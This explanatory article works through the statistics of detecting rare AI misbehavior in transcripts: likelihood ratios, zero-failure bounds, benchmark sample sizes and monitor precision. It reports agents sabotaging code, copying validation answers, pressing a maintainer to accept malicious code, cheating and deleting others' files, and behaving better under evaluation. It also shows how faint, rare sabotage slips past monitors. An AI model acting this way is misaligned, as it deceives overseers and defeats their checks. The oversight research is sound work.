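# Sample sizes and statistical power for detecting rare misbehavior in AI transcripts

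## What is being tested, and the statistics it needs

AI developers and outside evaluators judge a model's conduct largely by reading transcripts. A transcript records one episode, which is one run of a model on one task from start to finish. It includes the prompt, the model's outputs and actions and, where available, its written reasoning. Reviewers look for misbehavior such as sabotaging the assigned work, deliberately underperforming on a test of ability (sandbagging) or coordinating with other agents in ways their overseers did not intend or permit (collusion). Such behavior can be rare, and its meaning is often unclear from a single transcript. Reviewers can use statistics to decide how many transcripts they need to draw a conclusion, and most of the methods are decades old.

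Suppose an overseer gives a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own, a script that scans access logs for unauthorised logins, and asks for a faster version. The agent changes twelve lines. The script now runs in half the time and passes every test, but its main loop stops one entry early, so it never examines the last login in each file. Programmers often make this error by accident, but someone who wanted to hide a login could also make it on purpose. The agent's written reasoning is two sentences about speed, and the overseer must say whether the flaw was a mistake or sabotage.

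*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, calls a harmful action a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knew it was going against the user's intent and carried on. The post lists ten alarming incidents that turned out to have harmless explanations. In one, the model Kimi K2 Thinking kept copying validation answers into a prompt it was supposed to improve, and stopped once the test software made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. But sabotage is also possible. Scientific American reported that in 2026 an agent under test, running Anthropic's model Mythos 5, invented online identities and pressed a maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code.

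### Three questions about one agent

The overseer's immediate question is whether this transcript contains misbehavior. The direct evidence is the twelve lines and their context. Even ten thousand transcripts from the agent's other tasks would help only indirectly, by helping the overseer estimate how often the agent makes such errors innocently and how often it misbehaves.

A manager deciding whether to keep using the agent wants to know its misbehavior rate (also called the prevalence or base rate), which is the share of episodes in which the behavior occurs. More transcripts do help with this question. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce had a language model grade 8,600 real coding sessions. The model marked severe cases of one behavior, weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public collection.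 If the grades are right and the sessions are independent, the rate for sessions of that kind is likely between about 1.5% and 2.3%, allowing for sampling error. In 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own work, the share rounded to 0.0%, so a misbehavior rate is hard to interpret without knowing which episodes it covers.

Before releasing a model, a developer may ask whether it ever misbehaves in some drastic way, and one confirmed case is enough to answer yes. *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) gives the example of a bag of balls, where drawing a black ball proves that the bag held one. Drawing white balls can't prove that it held no black ones unless the whole bag has been seen. It only limits how common black balls can be. Anthropic has run into this problem with its own audits. Reviewing a series of cybersecurity incidents in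 2026, it acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

### Two ways to be wrong

A statistical test compares a null hypothesis, which is the innocent explanation, with an alternative. For a question about a single change, the null is that the agent made a mistake, and the alternative is that it sabotaged the change. For a question about rates, the null might be that the agent sabotages no more than one episode in a thousand, and the alternative is that its rate is higher. The test is a rule, fixed before anyone looks at the data, that determines for every possible observation whether to raise the alarm.

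An overseer who follows such a rule may accuse an agent that made an honest mistake (a type I error) or clear one that sabotaged the code (a type II error). Neyman and Pearson compared this to a court that can convict the innocent or acquit the guilty. They argued that mathematics can control the two risks, but that the investigator must decide how to balance them based on the consequences. The significance level is the largest probability of a false alarm that the overseer will accept when the null hypothesis is true, often 5% or 1%. Power is the probability that the test detects misbehavior of a stated size. The size has to be stated because a test with 90% power against an agent that sabotages half its episodes may have almost none against one that sabotages one in a thousand.

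Most overseers can't read every transcript closely, so they use a monitor, which is a person, a model or a classifier that gives each transcript a suspicion score or a flag. The monitor's true-positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of transcripts with misbehavior that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of transcripts without misbehavior that it flags.

Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, measured true-positive and false-positive rates on a task similar to the log-script case. A human researcher, standing in for a misaligned model, carried out ten AI safety projects honestly and then produced twelve sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors spent up to 90 minutes on each record, knowing that it had an even chance of being sabotaged. They had AI help and could rerun the code. They were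 told to count a bug as sabotage only if it was deliberate and would change the project's main result. When a record was flagged if an auditor put the chance of sabotage at 54% or more, the auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged records and 31% of honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised the true-positive rate to 82% and the false-positive rate to 73%.

A monitor's false-positive rate can differ from the significance level of a test built on it. The two are equal when the verdict depends on whether the monitor flags a single transcript. But if an overseer checks ten innocent transcripts using a monitor with a 31% false-positive rate, and accuses the agent if any transcript is flagged, the chance of a false accusation is 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or 98%.

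Because every threshold gives a different pair of rates, researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains AUROC to radiologists as the probability that a reader rates a random diseased patient as more suspicious than a random healthy one. In the paper's example, a reader rated 51 abnormal and 58 normal brain scans on a five-point scale. With ties counted as half, the reader ranked 2,642 of the 2,958 abnormal-normal pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.893. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; the auditors in the sabotage experiment reached 0.59.

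### What an observation is worth

Error rates describe how likely a flag is, given the truth. The overseer has the flag and wants the truth, and Bayes' rule makes the conversion. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of sabotage divided by the probability of innocence:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the agent sabotaged the work, divided by its probability if the agent did not. With the auditors' rates, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.51/0.31, or 1.65, and no flag has a ratio of 0.49/0.69, or 0.71. A flag therefore raises a 50% probability of sabotage to 62%, and a 1% probability to only about 1.6%.

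A flag is a crude summary, and the overseer of the log script can see more than the flag. The table gives invented but plausible probabilities for what a reviewer might find in a twelve-line change.

| What the reviewer finds | If honest | If sabotaged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| A flaw that the tests catch | 5% | 2% | 0.4 |
| A flaw that the tests miss | 4% | 28% | 7 |
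| A flaw that the tests miss, with a comment that misdescribes the code | 1% | 10% | 10 |

Suppose the overseer will tolerate false alarms on 5% of honest changes. Raising the alarm on every flaw that the tests catch uses up the whole allowance and catches 2% of sabotage, since a saboteur avoids flaws of that kind. Raising it on the bottom two rows costs the same 5% and catches 38%. Those rows have the highest likelihood ratios, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma states that this is always the way to choose: among all tests with a given false-alarm probability, none has more power than the one that raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. (If an observation falls exactly on the threshold, the test may have to decide by a weighted coin toss to use up the allowance exactly.)

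The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any other rule that has the same false-alarm probability. The observations flagged only by the likelihood-ratio rule and those flagged only by the other rule are equally probable under innocence. The first set has likelihood ratios above the threshold, and the second has ratios at or below it, so the second set cannot be more probable than the first under sabotage.

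Neyman and Pearson offered the hypothesis test as a rule for deciding how to act that would rarely mislead its user in the long run, not as a way to learn whether a particular hypothesis was true. An overseer who wants the probability that a particular agent sabotaged a particular script needs Bayes' rule, and therefore a prior probability, which a significance test does not require. Both approaches can use the likelihood ratio.

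The lemma requires each hypothesis to assign a definite probability to every observation. "The agent sabotaged the change" does not do this, because a careful saboteur and a clumsy one leave different traces, and a rule that is best against one may be poor against the other. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, faced a similar problem with groups of agents in which an unknown subset might be colluding. They know of no test that is best against every subset and think it likely that none exists. One can score the data against the most incriminating alternative or against an average of the alternatives, but no single statistic performed best on every task in their experiments. In practice, the lemma gives an upper limit on how well a test can perform, and an overseer with only rough guesses at the probabilities will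 not reach it.

### Average evidence per transcript

Likelihood ratios from independent transcripts multiply, so their logarithms add. That makes it possible to ask how much evidence a transcript contributes on average. The answer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P gives the probabilities of the possible observations under sabotage and Q gives them under innocence, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

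where the sum runs over all possible observations x. It is the average log-likelihood ratio when P is true. It equals zero only if the two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, in which case no number of transcripts can tell them apart.

The auditors' flags make a two-outcome example. Compare an agent that sabotages every episode with one that never does:

D = 0.51 × ln(0.51/0.31) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.69) = 0.254 − 0.168 = 0.086

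An overseer who wants a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of sabotage needs the log likelihood ratios to add up to ln 100, or 4.6. At 0.086 per transcript, that takes about 53 transcripts on average. A test with high power needs more, because some samples will fall below the average.

The order of the hypotheses matters. If the agent is innocent, evidence of innocence builds up at a rate of D(Q‖P), which here is 0.082 per transcript, nearly the same as D(P‖Q). But the two rates are very different if the monitor never flags an innocent transcript. As with the black ball, a single flag then proves misbehavior, so D(P‖Q) is infinite, while each unflagged transcript adds only a little evidence of innocence.

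### Short and rare are different problems

The log-likelihood ratio of a whole transcript is a sum over its steps, with each step conditioned on the ones before it. A twelve-line change with two sentences of reasoning has few steps, and most of them look the same whether the agent was careless or hostile. Length alone does not solve this, since the auditors in the sabotage experiment did little better than guessing even with the logged commands and file changes of entire research projects.

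Rarity poses a different problem. If an agent sabotages one episode in a hundred, the other ninety-nine transcripts contain no trace of it, no matter how long they are or how carefully someone reads them. Even if the sabotage is so conspicuous that a monitor catches every case without false alarms, the overseer needs 100 transcripts on average to find the first one.

Sabotage that is both faint and rare is far harder to detect than sabotage that is only one of these. If an agent sabotages 1% of its episodes, auditors who flag 51% of sabotaged transcripts and 31% of honest ones will flag 31.2% of its transcripts, against 31% for an agent that never sabotages. This gap in flag rates is a hundred times smaller than in the earlier comparison. Because the KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of a small gap, the evidence per transcript falls about 9,000-fold, to 0.0000093. Reaching a likelihood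 ratio of 100 now takes around 490,000 transcripts on average, even if the overseer knows the false-positive rate exactly, compared with 53 for faint but constant sabotage and 100 for conspicuous but rare sabotage. A better monitor or a fuller record therefore helps most when the evidence is faint, and more transcripts help most when the behavior is obvious but rare.

### Independence

All these counts assume that transcripts are independent, meaning that under each hypothesis, the contents of one transcript don't change the probabilities for the next. Most sample-size formulas rely on this assumption, but transcripts that share a prompt, a codebase or a reviewer can easily violate it. For example, if five auditors flag the same record and each flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.65, multiplying the ratios gives 1.65⁵, or about 12. But if all five auditors reacted to the same odd line of code,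 their flags together provide little more evidence than one would.

The sabotage experiment's 104 audits cover only 22 records, all from one saboteur, so many of the audits are related. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC treats every case as independent, and would give the auditors' AUROC of 0.59 a 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.70. Shenoy and colleagues kept related audits together by resampling whole experiments and whole auditors, and their interval is wider, from 0.37 to 0.77.

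## How many transcripts it takes to bound a rare rate

Drawing only white balls from a bag limits how common black balls can be, and the limit takes one line to calculate. Suppose the manager who must decide whether to keep the coding agent has transcripts of n independent episodes, reads them without error and finds no sabotage. If the agent sabotages a share p of its episodes, each transcript is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The manager can rule out a rate of p or more once n is large enough that

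(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, this gives 2.996/0.01005, or 298.1, so the manager needs 299 clean transcripts. The 5% is the risk of clearing an agent whose rate is 1%, not of accusing an innocent one.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the manager needs about 3/p clean transcripts, and n clean transcripts put an upper bound of about 3/n on the rate. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients.

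Samples often contain a failure or two. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit, covers these cases too. If k of n transcripts show misbehavior, the upper bound is the rate at which a sample would contain k or fewer such transcripts only 5% of the time. For one failure, the condition is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

which gives n of about 4.7/p. For two failures, n is about 6.3/p.

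| Rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

The more work an agent will do, the lower the bound needs to be. An agent that runs a million episodes a month and sabotages one in 10,000 of them sabotages 100 a month, and ruling out that rate takes 30,000 clean transcripts. If all 8,600 coding sessions that Transluce graded had been clean, the bound would have been about one in 2,900.

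A test that allows one or two failures needs more transcripts than one that allows none, but it is less likely to fail a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing a test that allows no failures in 299 transcripts. That chance rises to 92% if the test allows one failure in 473 transcripts, and to 97% if it allows two in 628. All three tests pass an agent with a 1% failure rate no more than 5% of the time.

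The manager has to choose among these tests before reading any transcripts. Someone who plans to read 299 transcripts, finds one failure and then continues to 473 gives the agent a second chance to pass, so an agent with a 1% failure rate passes this improvised test 7.6% of the time.

The table also assumes that the reader catches every case. If a monitor instead catches 80% of sabotaged transcripts, and a reviewer correctly dismisses all of its false alarms, then a true rate of 1% yields confirmed sabotage in 0.8% of transcripts. The manager now needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.992, or 373, transcripts without a confirmed case. As a rule of thumb, the manager can divide the original number by the monitor's true-positive rate. A monitor that catches half the cases would raise the requirement to 598.

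UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model as a monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations. Its staff checked the monitor against cases they had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some, the institute treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

### What a clean run is worth

The zero-failure bound tells the manager which rates to rule out, but not how far a clean run should shift an opinion the manager already holds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out with likelihood ratios. The paper compares two hypotheses about a model: that it produces harmful outputs at an elevated rate p, or that it does so at an acceptable rate rp, where r is less than 1. Most of the examples set r at 0.5, since a halving is the improvement that safety reports most commonly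 claim. If n independent prompts draw no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

A ratio below 1 favors the acceptable rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean run on AdvBench gives a ratio of 0.07, which lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

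To push the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ, an evaluator needs about −ln τ / [p(1 − r)] prompts. The rule of three is the special case in which the acceptable rate is zero and τ is 0.05. With the same τ, distinguishing a rate of 1% from an acceptable rate of 0.5% takes 595 clean prompts, compared with 299 when the acceptable rate is zero, because a model with a 0.5% rate would also produce some harmful outputs.

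Kaur derives τ from the stakes and the prior odds. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is unsafe are O before the test. Release is then the better choice if the odds after the test are at most 1/L, so the test must reach a ratio of τ = 1/(L × O). If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

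Any limit on the number of prompts therefore implies a lowest rate that a clean run can say much about. If an evaluator can afford N independent prompts, that rate is about

p_min = −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the feasible maximum. Even if a run of that size finds no misbehavior, it can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000, and it can't cut them by a factor of 100 if the rate is below about one in 11,000. The paper uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given budget. Rescoring or summarising the same outputs can't raise this ceiling.

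The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and an evaluator with more money can exceed it. But ten times as many prompts lower the boundary only tenfold, and an episode in which an agent works for hours costs far more than a single prompt. Counting borderline outputs as well can help, because it raises the rate being measured. Importance sampling can also help, by concentrating the tests on situations where misbehavior is most likely.

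### One failure against a clean sheet

Kaur also asks when a single harmful output carries more evidence than a clean run. With one harmful output in n prompts, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹

With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 0.1%, this is 1.54 for the harmful output and 0.77 for a clean run. The harmful output is the stronger evidence, though neither is strong. The two are equally strong at a rate of about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. Kaur finds that the clean run is stronger evidence above that rate, for example 1.4 times as strong at 1%.

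If the elevated rate is 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful outputs from an unsafe model and between two and three from an acceptable one. A single harmful output is fewer than either hypothesis predicts, and it favors the acceptable rate by a factor of nearly 7. A clean run favors the acceptable rate even more strongly. Kaur notes that one harmful output is no evidence either way when the elevated rate is 0.27%, twice the crossing rate. One harmful output therefore counts against the model, but less than a clean run counts in its favor, only when the elevated rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

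All of this applies to questions about rates. When the question is whether a model can ever produce a certain output, one reproduced case has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by the probability that the finding is a false positive, so a 1% chance of error gives a ratio of 100. A run with no cases has a ratio close to 1, because a model that rarely produces the output would usually pass too.

### Why attack success is the wrong measure

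Red teams, groups that try to provoke a model into harmful behavior, often report their success rates. Kaur argues that we can't tell from these rates how strongly a failed attempt suggests that a model is safe. Let q₁ be the probability that a red team's procedure elicits harmful behavior from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. Each failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

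Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a procedure works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful attempt cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. A fixed benchmark distinguishing rates of 0.1% and 0.05% needs about 4,400 clean prompts for the same reduction. If the procedure works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five unsuccessful attempts cut the odds only 7.6-fold. If it works on 90% of both, an unsuccessful attempt is no evidence, even though the success rate on unsafe models is the same in all three cases.

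To use this result, a red team has to measure q₁ on a model it knows to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. Laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. The measured q₁ will be too high if the model under test recognises evaluations and behaves better during them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model the team knows to be acceptable.

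The red team also has to count a hundred messages from one expert as a single attempt if each message is shaped by the model's last reply. A second independent attempt must start over without information from the first, preferably with a different person.

### How large current benchmarks are

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published benchmarks. The largest, a version of the multiple-choice test SafetyBench, has 2,100 items, while StrongREJECT has 313 prompts and HarmBench has 400. All except XSTest, which has 250, have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1%. None has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% rate of harmful outputs would produce none on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

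The audit is a sample-size calculation based on harm rates that Kaur assumed rather than measured. The benchmarks also measure different things. XSTest, for example, mostly checks whether models refuse harmless requests, so a clean result on it would be weak evidence about harm even with a million prompts.

A clean run also bounds the rate only for the kind of prompt in the sample. Using two methods of representing text as numbers, Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. The comparison covers ordinary use, and such benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers write. But to apply a benchmark's bound to deployment, a developer needs a separate argument that the benchmark's prompts resemble those in deployment.

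An exact bound can apply to a different rate from the one the reader wants to know. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for that share runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and a reader who wants to know how often users receive a harmful response needs the rate per response. That rate can't be calculated from the card because it didn't give the number of harmful responses.

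### Comparing two models

Buyers and regulators often want to know which of two models misbehaves less, and this takes far more data than bounding one rate. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs needed for each model is about

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here the significance level sets z_α and the power sets z_β. For a one-sided test at 5% with 80% power, they are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18. By this formula, telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 0.5% takes 3,679 runs per model, which matches Kaur's figure. A two-sided test, which allows for either model having the higher rate, takes 4,670.

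The number is so large because chance affects both counts. In 3,679 runs each, the models would misbehave about 37 and 18 times. The expected gap is 18, with a standard deviation of about 7.4, so in a smaller sample chance would often hide or reverse the difference. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the power is only 23%, and none of the eight benchmarks reaches 80%. If both rates were ten times lower, the test would need about 37,000 runs per model.

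Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and one of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a file that another team was still using. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%.

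If those scores were the true rates, separating Astra from Fable would take

6.18 × (0.008 × 0.992 + 0.041 × 0.959) / 0.033² ≈ 268

or about 270 independent runs per model. The formula is only approximate when it predicts so few cases of cheating. The table compares Astra with four other models. Its last row comes from an exact test, because the formula breaks down for so few runs.

| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) compared with | Score | Independent runs needed per model |
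|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | about 13,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | about 270 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | about 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | about 10 |

Gray Swan probably ran each model more than 125 times. It ran each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal, which would make 125 runs per model if every scenario had one variant. Every score would then be a multiple of 0.8%, but the 4.1% score is not, so some scenarios probably had several variants.

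Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. Repeated runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, so the effective sample size can be well below the number of runs. If two models had true rates of 0.8% and 4.1%, a test with 140 independent runs per model would detect the difference only about 56% of the time.

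In a sample of that size, the scores correspond to roughly one case of cheating for Astra and six for Fable. If both models cheated at the same rate, a split at least this lopsided in Astra's favor would occur about 6% of the time. Astra may well cheat less than Fable on these scenarios, but the scores alone don't quite meet the usual 5% standard. Because both models faced the same tasks, comparing them scenario by scenario might meet it. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

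### The precedent in software reliability

Engineers faced the same limits with flight-control software. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of such systems to occur less than about once in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software, or 34 years for ten thousand copies running in parallel.

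Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but this still took far too much testing. Another was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 uses, they fail together only once in ten billion. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as before. An overseer who multiplies the miss rates of two monitors also assumes that they fail independently.

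Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible amount of testing can determine whether software is this reliable, but they did not show that such reliability is impossible.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if an observer starts with almost no opinion about a system and sees it run for some period without failing, the chance that it will get through another period of the same length is only about 50%. The same is true of transcripts. If every misbehavior rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after n clean transcripts the probability that the next m will all be clean is

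(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 3,000 clean transcripts, an agent has about a 50% chance of completing another 3,000 episodes without misbehaving, and a 0.3% chance of completing another million.

The natural reply is that everyone starts with some opinion. An overseer may have tested an earlier version of the agent, or may know how its developer trained it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper posted online in 2022, recommends putting such knowledge into the prior openly because it is "better to be candid than conservative", and partly because supposedly neutral priors can give different results. After 299 clean transcripts, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper bound of 1.0%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives 0.64%.

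The paper also warns that a deliberately cautious bound can distort later calculations. A manager who treats the 1% bound as the agent's actual rate will expect ten acts of sabotage in the next 1,000 episodes, while the average rate under the equal-likelihood prior implies about three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related point that combining several cautious bounds gives an even more cautious result. Suppose a reviewer checks 299 transcripts for ten kinds of misbehavior and finds none. The bound on the total rate of misbehavior is still 1%, because all 299 transcripts were free of all ten kinds, but adding up ten separate 1% bounds would put it at 10%.

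Prior evidence can replace some of the transcripts. If an overseer has 2,000 clean transcripts from a previous version of an agent and can justify counting them in full for the new version, about 1,000 new clean ones are enough to bound the rate at 0.1%. Counting the old transcripts in full is hard to justify, because a small change in training can alter how a model behaves.

When the rate is very low, modest prior evidence of safety doesn't reduce the number of transcripts needed to a practical level. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent sabotages one episode in a million, and a 90% chance that it never sabotages any. Lowering that 10% to 1% takes 2.4 million clean transcripts, and starting from 50% would take 4.6 million. If the overseer can review only 3,000, a clean result reduces the odds of sabotage by just 0.3%, so nearly all of the final confidence has to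 come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded that, after any feasible amount of testing, only someone who was already almost certain that software was extremely reliable could claim that it was. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends that developers state that clean runs cannot certify safety and say what other evidence they are relying on.

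## What one short transcript can show about intent

An overseer judging a single transcript starts from a prior too. For the agent that rewrote the log script, the natural prior is its misbehavior rate on similar work. If it sabotages one episode in 10,000, the odds of sabotage before anyone reads the transcript are 1 to 9,999. Sabotage is then as likely as an honest mistake only if the transcript's likelihood ratio is about 10,000.

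A monitor's flag rarely provides that much evidence. If the monitor catches 80% of sabotaged transcripts, its flag has a likelihood ratio of at least 10,000 only if it flags no more than 0.008% (0.8/10,000) of innocent ones. Even at that limit, half of its flags would be false alarms. An overseer who wants to be 95% sure that a flagged transcript is sabotaged needs odds of 19 to 1, so the monitor can flag no more than about 0.0004% of innocent transcripts, or one in about 240,000.

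The table shows the chance that a flagged transcript contains misbehavior, for a monitor that catches 80% of cases.

| Misbehavior rate | 5% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.008% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 14% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 44% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 7% | 50% |

If one transcript in 10,000 contains misbehavior, only about one in 600 flags from a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate is correct. The same monitor looks excellent in an experiment where half the transcripts contain misbehavior.

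An overseer who relies on a monitor being very precise must also show that it is. The zero-failure bound applies to false alarms as well as misbehavior. Ruling out a false-positive rate above 0.008% requires 2.996/0.00008, or about 37,000, innocent transcripts with no false alarms. If there is one false alarm, it requires about 59,000.

Confirming that so many transcripts are innocent is hard. Among 37,000 ordinary transcripts from this agent, three or four would contain sabotage, and the monitor should flag about three of them. Someone would have to judge whether each of those flags was a false alarm, which is what the monitor is supposed to help with. Transcripts from an older, trusted model avoid this problem, but that model's honest mistakes may look different from the agent's.

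A less precise monitor can still help an overseer decide what to read closely. With a 5% false-positive rate, it flags about 500 innocent transcripts in every 10,000 and has an 80% chance of catching the one bad transcript among them. Each flagged transcript then has a 0.16% chance of containing sabotage, so a reviewer needs further, independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 625 to reach even odds.

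### Why a longer transcript may add nothing

A longer record gives the overseer more chances to find such evidence. The overseer can add up the log-likelihood ratios of its steps:

ln Λ = Σ ln [P(step | earlier steps, sabotage) / P(step | earlier steps, honest work)]

On this scale, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 corresponds to a total of 9.2. The table covers a longer version of the log-script episode, again with invented probabilities.

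| Step | If honest | If sabotaged | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the script and a sample log | 95% | 95% | 1 | 0 |
| Writes a flaw that the tests miss | 4% | 28% | 7 | 1.95 |
| Runs the tests | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| Compares old and new output, and ignores a missing entry | 1% | 5% | 5 | 1.61 |
| Tells the user that the outputs match | 30% | 90% | 3 | 1.10 |

The five steps have a combined likelihood ratio of 105, which raises the chance of sabotage from one in 10,000 to about 1%. Reading the script and running the tests don't change the ratio, because an honest agent does both as often as a saboteur. A thousand more steps like these wouldn't change it either, while four more steps with a ratio of 3 each would raise the chance of sabotage to 46%.

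A step can also be evidence of honesty, as a warning to the user about the missing entry would be. A careful saboteur will therefore act like an honest agent at every step except the one that does the damage. The transcript then can't provide more evidence of sabotage than that one step does, however long it is, and the step provides none if honest agents take it as often as saboteurs do.

The experiment on sabotaged AI safety research offers some evidence on length. Across its 12 sabotaged projects, Shenoy and colleagues found almost no correlation between a project's stored size and the share of its major flaws that human auditors identified. The number of logged file edits had a correlation of 0.53 with that share, which is not quite significant at the 5% level with so few projects. In one project, a single late step exposed a planted flaw, and all five auditors identified it within 30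 minutes, but none identified either of the project's other two major flaws.

More reading time helped little, if at all. The auditors' AUROC was 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after 60 and 0.59 after 90. The 95% interval for the overall change is −0.13 to +0.24.

### What the agent's reasoning adds

A careless agent and a hostile one may take the same actions, but the reasoning that many models write before acting, called the chain of thought, may reveal their purpose. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) measured how much this reasoning helps. The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, received one of three views of each episode: the actions and final answer, the reasoning alone, or everything. Its score was its true-positive rate multiplied by the share of innocent transcripts it left unflagged, so flagging transcripts by coin toss would score 0.25.

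Monitors given only an agent's actions got mediocre scores, those given only its reasoning did much better, and those given everything generally did best. Scores also tended to rise with the length of the reasoning. A developer can therefore make an agent easier to monitor by replacing it with a smaller model that reasons for longer, though matching the original's ability this way takes more compute.

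Guan and colleagues chose this score because it doesn't depend on how common the misbehavior is, which lets them compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it can't show how likely a flagged transcript is to contain misbehavior. A monitor that catches 80% of cases with a 0.01% false positive rate scores 0.80, and so does one that catches 89% with a 10% false positive rate. Their flags have likelihood ratios of 8,000 and 8.9, respectively.

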